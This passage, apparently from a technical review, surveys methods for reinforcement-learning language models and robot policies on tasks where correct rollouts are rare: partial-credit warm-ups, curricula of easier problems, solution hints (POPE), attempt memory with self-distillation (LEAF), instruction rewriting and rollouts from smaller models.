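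Partial credit alone didn't solve the puzzles. The share of tests passed stopped rising after about 100 steps, when fewer than 1 in 10,000 programs passed every test. A program can get partial credit without being close to a solution. For example, a program that rejects every tape passes all the tests in which rejection is correct.

Sun and colleagues therefore used partial credit only as a warm-up, then switched back to the all-or-nothing reward. The share of fully correct programs stayed below 1 percent for about 450 more steps, then jumped to nearly 100 percent. They call this sudden success after a long plateau "grokking."

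The size of the run helps explain how a model can learn during such a plateau. Each step drew 16 rollouts for each of 48 puzzles, or 768 in total. At a success rate of 0.01 percent, a correct program would appear about once every 13 steps, or about 35 times in 450 steps. All the puzzles in the family call for similar programs, so a success on one can help with the other 741 training puzzles. The warm-up therefore only has to make full solutions common enough that a few are sampled and earn the ordinary reward.

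The same plateau and jump occurred with a 14-billion-parameter model and on another family of puzzles, although performance on those puzzles collapsed when training continued for too long. Sun and colleagues also tried to shorten the plateau. Adding as many as three stored successes to a puzzle's later groups made the jump happen earlier but slowed improvement afterward. Showing the model its failed tests and letting it continue writing also made the jump happen earlier, but training became less stable and the model often kept its original wrong program.

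The warm-up failed on PREPEND, a harder family. The share of tests passed rose a little and leveled off, while the share of fully correct programs stayed at zero. Partial credit also needs a task that a program can score in parts. If the answer to a mathematics problem is 72, an answer of 71 isn't necessarily closer to a correct derivation than an answer of 7. Sun and colleagues suggest grading rubrics, step checkers and proof checkers as substitutes. But someone can write tests before anyone has a working program, so this approach can apply to a task that nobody has solved.

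### Easier problems that teach the missing skill

Training on other problems can also make a first correct rollout more likely. Prakash and Buvanesh found that four training methods failed on star graphs with 10 branches and paths of 10 nodes. They then reran the simplest method, Dr. GRPO, changing only the data so that half of the training problems were smaller graphs with 5 branches and paths of 5 nodes. The model learned to solve the large graphs as well.

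Graphs that were easy in only one dimension didn't help. With 2 branches and paths of 5 nodes, the model learned to check two branches and then commit to an answer, which fails when there are ten. With 5 branches and paths of 2 nodes, the destination is directly connected to the center, so the model learned to look up that connection and showed no sign of following a branch and backing up. In both runs, the average training reward leveled off near 0.5 because the model solved the easy half of the data and none of the hard half.

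It is hard to know beforehand which easier problems will be useful for training. Prakash and Buvanesh avoided having to choose by mixing all three kinds of smaller graph with the large ones in equal proportions. The model learned to solve all four kinds, so the unhelpful graphs did not stop it from learning from the useful ones.

The researchers think the model learned skills such as following a branch to its end without inventing connections, returning to the center, and trying the branches in turn. A model with these skills searches over a few useful routines instead of over individual tokens. In support of this explanation, the helper model trained only on the 5-by-5 graphs solved most of the large graphs without ever receiving a reward on one, so it must have learned the necessary skills on the small ones.

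The choice of easier problems mattered in Manufactoria too. Sun and colleagues trained a model on basic puzzles, then on one of two intermediate families of similar difficulty, and finally on HAS. One family asked for factories that recognize repeating color patterns, and the other for factories that read the colors on the tape as binary digits and check whether the number is large enough. The model mastered HAS almost completely after the pattern puzzles, but its success rate stayed low after the number puzzles. HAS also requires finding a pattern in the tape, so the kind of reasoning the intermediate puzzles require seems to matter more than their difficulty.

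All of this requires some success on the easier problems. If the model fails those as well, adding them only produces more all-wrong groups.

### Easier problems that slow down hard ones

Qu and colleagues found the opposite effect in mathematics. They trained on their set of 256 hard problems, either alone or mixed with 256 easier ones that the base model solved about 30 percent of the time. With the mixture, performance on the hard problems improved faster at first but leveled off below that of the run on hard problems alone. Adding problems that the model solved about 60 percent of the time gave even worse results. At the end of training, pass@1 on the hard set was 13.6 percent without easy problems, 8.2 percent with 256 of them and 2.2 percent with 1,000.

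They attribute this to ray interference, a term from earlier work on training one network for several tasks. All the problems share the model's parameters, and the problems that already produce rewards drive most of the training. For easy problems with a success probability of 30 percent, 94 percent of groups of 8 contain both right and wrong rollouts and so provide a training signal. If every hard problem had a success probability of 0.57 percent, the base model's average on that set, only about 4.5 percent of groups would. The easy problems would then supply about 20 times as many groups with a signal.

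Less training on the hard problems may be part of the cause. They make up only about a fifth of the mixture with 1,000 easy ones, so a run of the same length would visit each hard problem about a fifth as often as a run on the hard problems alone.

A smaller experiment trained a model on one hard problem and one easy one. When the easy problem was unrelated, the model took much longer to solve the hard problem than when it trained on the hard problem alone. Qu and colleagues give conflicting accounts of the effect of a closely related easy problem. They write in the main text that it slightly sped up learning on the hard problem, but in a figure caption that it made learning take many more steps.

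Even if the main text is right, the effect was small compared with the one on star graphs. One likely reason is that the same procedure solves every star graph, with larger graphs only requiring more steps, while two mathematics problems may have nothing in common beyond algebra. Qu and colleagues judged how related two problems were by comparing the base model's numerical representations of their texts. This comparison may detect a shared topic but miss a shared method of solution.

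The starting points also differed. The model had no observed success on the large star graphs, so adding easier graphs couldn't slow its progress. It occasionally solved the hard mathematics problems and was already learning from those successes through ordinary GRPO, so adding easier problems could slow it down. A fairer comparison would fix the amount of training on hard problems and vary only whether the easier problems use the same technique as the hard ones.

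Easy problems can still be worth including for other reasons. Adding 256 of them raised pass@1 on the 2025 AIME from 49.6 to 57.2 percent, and adding 1,000 raised it to 61.9 percent. The AIME is closer in difficulty to the easy problems than to the hard ones, so a developer who looked only at that score would miss the worse results on the hard set.

### Starting from part of a known solution

Qu and colleagues propose privileged on-policy exploration (POPE), which gives the model the beginning of a correct solution as a hint. For each hard problem, they cut a reference solution, such as one written by a person, at several evenly spaced points and choose the shortest beginning from which the base model succeeds at least once. If none works, they use a random piece from the first quarter of the solution. They prompt the model to study the partial solution and complete it.

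Half of the training prompts on hard problems include the hint, and half show only the problem. The hint is part of the prompt, so the update trains the model only on text it wrote itself. The hint stays the same throughout training, whereas earlier work with models that write short answers had to adjust the hint's length as training went on.

The model has to solve the problem without a hint in the end, so what it learns with one must carry over. Suppose that every successful solution passes through some intermediate point, such as a key lemma. Then

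p = chance of reaching the point × chance of finishing from there

If both chances are 1 percent, p is 0.0001, and a group of 8 contains a success 0.08 percent of the time. If training with hints raises the chance of finishing to 50 percent, p rises to 0.005 even if the model is no better at reaching the point, and about 4 percent of groups without a hint contain a success. Training on those successes then makes the model more likely to reach the point on its own.

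This works only if the model sometimes reaches a similar point without help. Qu and colleagues argue that long reasoning makes this more likely. A model often restates what it has read, checks earlier steps and starts again, so guided rollouts also pass through ideas close to the beginning of the problem. The model can reach some of these ideas unaided, and training on guided rollouts has taught it how to continue from them.

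To test the explanation, they told the model not to repeat, paraphrase or mention any part of the hint, and to begin with the next new step. It then solved more problems with hints but fewer without them. On one problem they examined closely, the model trained under the original instruction reused several ideas from the hint when working without it, while the model trained under the stricter instruction took a different, weaker approach.

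This fits their account, but also a simpler one. When the model restates a hint, the restatement becomes part of its output, and training reinforces it if the answer is correct. POPE may therefore teach the model some of the hint's content directly, and forbidding restatement would also block this learning.

The table shows pass@1 and pass@16 in percent after training with and without hints. The model received no hints in these tests.

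| Training problems | Hard set, no hints | Hard set, POPE | HMMT 2025, no hints | HMMT 2025, POPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 hard | 13.6 / 32.9 | 15.5 / 42.5 | 31.0 / 63.8 | 37.8 / 67.5 |
| 256 hard, 256 easy | 8.2 / 23.8 | 14.3 / 38.9 | 37.2 / 62.8 | 38.1 / 67.2 |
| 256 hard, 1,000 easy | 2.2 / 25.1 | 14.0 / 36.4 | 37.0 / 60.1 | 40.5 / 70.4 |

When the model trained on hard problems alone, the hints raised pass@1 on the hard set by only 2 points but pass@16 by almost 10 points, or about 25 more problems out of 256. The hints made a much larger difference to pass@1 when training included easy problems. With 1,000 easy problems, hard problems without hints were an even smaller share of the prompts under POPE than without it, yet the model still learned them. This is evidence that lack of practice was not the main cause of the slowdown. The improvement on HMMT, a difficult student competition,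 suggests that the model learned more than the answers to particular training problems.

POPE still left more than half of the hard set unsolved in 16 attempts. It depends on the base model's ability to follow a hint and finish the solution, and Qu and colleagues expect it to fall short when the model lacks the knowledge a problem requires. It also needs a reference solution, which most mathematics training sets include but open research problems lack. ExTra needs no reference solution because it restarts from the model's own failed attempts, but its only guide to which beginnings are promising is token entropy.

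### Imitating the solution instead

In the same study, fine-tuning the model on full reference solutions did much worse than using solutions as hints. It gave a pass@1 of 2.0 percent on the hard set and lowered the model's score on the 2025 AIME from 48.1 to 33.9 percent.

Solutions written by people are usually short and skip the checking and backtracking that a reasoning model relies on. Qu and colleagues found that a model trained on these solutions for a long time memorized them and produced less varied outputs. When they stopped training early, the model could not write reliably in either its own style or that of the solutions.

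They also trained the model to imitate solutions that joined the beginning of the reference solution to a successful ending written by the base model. This reached a pass@1 of 5.1 percent on the hard set, still well below the 13.6 percent of ordinary GRPO. Further reinforcement learning from that starting point solved barely more hard problems than ordinary reinforcement learning did. The student in Exploration-Distillation did benefit from imitation, but it copied solutions written by a version of its own base model. The trouble here seems to come from imitating text that the model would rarely write itself.

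### Remembering earlier attempts

GRPO samples every rollout in a group from the same prompt, so a failed attempt has no effect on the next one until the model's weights change. *Explore with Memory, Learn without It* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) shows that this wastes many attempts. Among 24 independent samples per problem on MBPP+, a set of short programming tasks, more than three-quarters of the failures reproduced the test output of an earlier failure on the same problem.

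The LEAF method prompts the model with its previous answer, the verdict and any feedback, and instructs it to write a corrected solution. The feedback includes failed tests for programs, but only whether the answer was right for mathematics. Every fifth attempt starts from scratch, because otherwise the model might keep refining one bad approach.

Within 24 graded attempts per problem, LEAF solved 80.8 percent of problems with Qwen3-8B, averaged over four benchmarks, while independent sampling solved 77.4 percent. With Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, the figures were 84.5 and 78.2 percent. LEAF matched the final result of independent sampling with about a quarter as many graded attempts, but used 1.7 to 1.9 times as much computation over all 24, because its prompts are longer and each fresh start includes an ungraded draft.

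The feedback was most useful when it described the failure. After a failed attempt on MBPP+, feedback raised the chance that Qwen3-8B's next program passed the visible tests from 17 to 55 percent. On MATH500, where the feedback only indicated whether the answer was correct, it raised the chance of a correct next answer from 20 to 30 percent.

Showing the model its previous answer can also lead it to repeat a mistake. On MATH500, Qwen3-8B with LEAF repeated its previous wrong answer 52 percent of the time. When the prompt included the verdict but not the answer, this fell to 12 percent, and the next attempt was correct more often. LEAF as a whole still did better with the previous answer included, by 1 to 2 points over the four benchmarks.

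A memory of one problem does not help with the next, so LEAF also transfers what it has found into the model's weights. It collects the prompts, including their memories, that led to correct answers. The model then writes a new solution from the problem alone, and training moves its probability for each token toward the probability it would assign given the successful prompt. This is called self-distillation because the same model is both teacher and student.

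With LEAF, Qwen3-8B averaged 64.7 percent accuracy on separate test problems, compared with 63.1 percent with GRPO and 59.4 percent before training. Training it to imitate rewritten versions of the same correct solutions gave 58.2 percent. Averaged over the two models tested, LEAF's solutions were about 60 percent longer than the untrained model's, and some of the gain may come from the extra length.

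Self-distillation needs only one correct rollout from the whole search, while GRPO needs correct and incorrect rollouts in the same group. With either method, a problem with no correct rollout contributes nothing to the update.

Chen and colleagues used ordinary benchmarks and didn't separately test problems with no observed success. LEAF solved some problems that independent sampling missed, but a problem with 24 failed samples could still have a success probability of up to about 12 percent. The method doesn't need a written solution, but it needs a reliable way to grade each attempt, and a mathematics problem that nobody has solved has no known answer to grade against.

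### Rewriting the prompt

A different prompt can change the whole course of an attempt, rather than changing it one token at a time as random sampling does. Jiang, Marangola and colleagues (2026) used this in *Prompt Driven Exploration* to train robots controlled by a model that takes camera images and a written instruction as input. A second model analyzes the failed attempts to identify what went wrong, then rewrites the instruction.

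In one simulated task, the instruction was "close the microwave", and the robot arm picked up a nearby mug instead. The second model suggested "push on the microwave door until it shuts", and the arm closed the door without any change to the robot policy's weights. The reward depends only on whether the robot completes the original task, so a strangely worded instruction can still earn it.

The robot has to follow the original instruction after training, so the trainer uses that instruction more often as its success rate rises. Each update also averages the log-probabilities of the robot's actions under the original and rewritten instructions, so an action discovered with one instruction becomes more likely with the other.

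Jiang and colleagues tested the method starting from zero observed success. On one simulated task, rewritten instructions produced a success rate of 4 percent before any training, and training raised it to 78 percent. Ordinary PPO, PPO with a novelty bonus from random network distillation, and PPO with a separate model that scored the robot's progress all stayed at zero at every reported checkpoint.

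On another task, every attempt failed at first, even with rewritten instructions, but the success rate reached 82 percent by step 120. The robot trained on several tasks at once, so the first success may have come from a better instruction or from skills learned on the other tasks.

The gain came from the second model's diagnosis of the failures, which is outside information even though it contains no solution. Random paraphrases of the instructions, written without looking at the failures, worked about as well as no rewriting.

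The results with language models were much weaker, and both experiments started with success rates above zero. On programming problems, rewritten prompts improved accuracy early in training, but the ordinary method was more accurate by the end. On the 30 problems of the 2026 AIME, used for both training and testing, rewritten prompts gave a modest early gain but made no difference by the end.

One possible reason is that the robot already knew how to push a door and only misunderstood what to do. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that new prompts can bring out only abilities the model already has. A mathematics problem usually states its goal clearly, and rewording it doesn't supply a missing idea. If nobody knows how to solve the problem, the second model can still point out mistakes in an attempt, but its suggestions are no more reliable than its understanding of the problem.

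### Rollouts from smaller and weaker models

A different model may find a solution that the trained model misses, even if the different model is worse on average. In *Smaller Models are Natural Explorers for Policy-Level Diversity in GRPO*, Xu, Ren and colleagues (2026) found that on AIME problems, a 4-billion-parameter base model overtook an 8-billion-parameter one at 32 samples per problem and a 14-billion-parameter one at around 200.

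One method starts training with rollouts generated entirely by a smaller, frozen model, then gradually shifts generation to the large model over the first half of training. With a 1.7-billion-parameter model as the sampler, an 8-billion-parameter model reached 23.8 percent on the 2024 AIME, compared with 15.0 percent for ordinary GRPO.

The accuracy gain seems to come from the variety of the small model's rollouts. When Xu and colleagues kept only a subset of them that was no more varied than the large model's, accuracy fell back to 14.7 percent. When they used the small model throughout, accuracy rose quickly at first, then leveled off and declined, probably because the large model was learning from text increasingly unlike its own.

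Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Boosting LLM Exploration via Weak-Model Guidance in RLVR*, use a weaker model only to begin the solution. Models with 1 or 2 billion parameters write solutions in advance. On 20 percent of its training prompts, a 7-billion-parameter model receives the opening of one of these solutions and writes the rest. The opening ends where the larger model's entropy drops most sharply from one step to the next, which indicates that it has adapted to the unfamiliar text.

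The procedure resembles POPE, except that these beginnings don't come from a known solution and may be misleading. They lowered the average reward during training but produced more groups with both right and wrong rollouts. The trained model generally did better than one trained with plain GRPO, and its advantage in pass@k grew with k.

Neither study tested its method separately on problems with no observed success. Both methods need only a second model and a verifier, so they can run without a reference solution. But a weaker model is unlikely to solve a problem that every stronger model fails to solve. If its rollouts or partial solutions never lead to a correct answer, the group still has no gradient.
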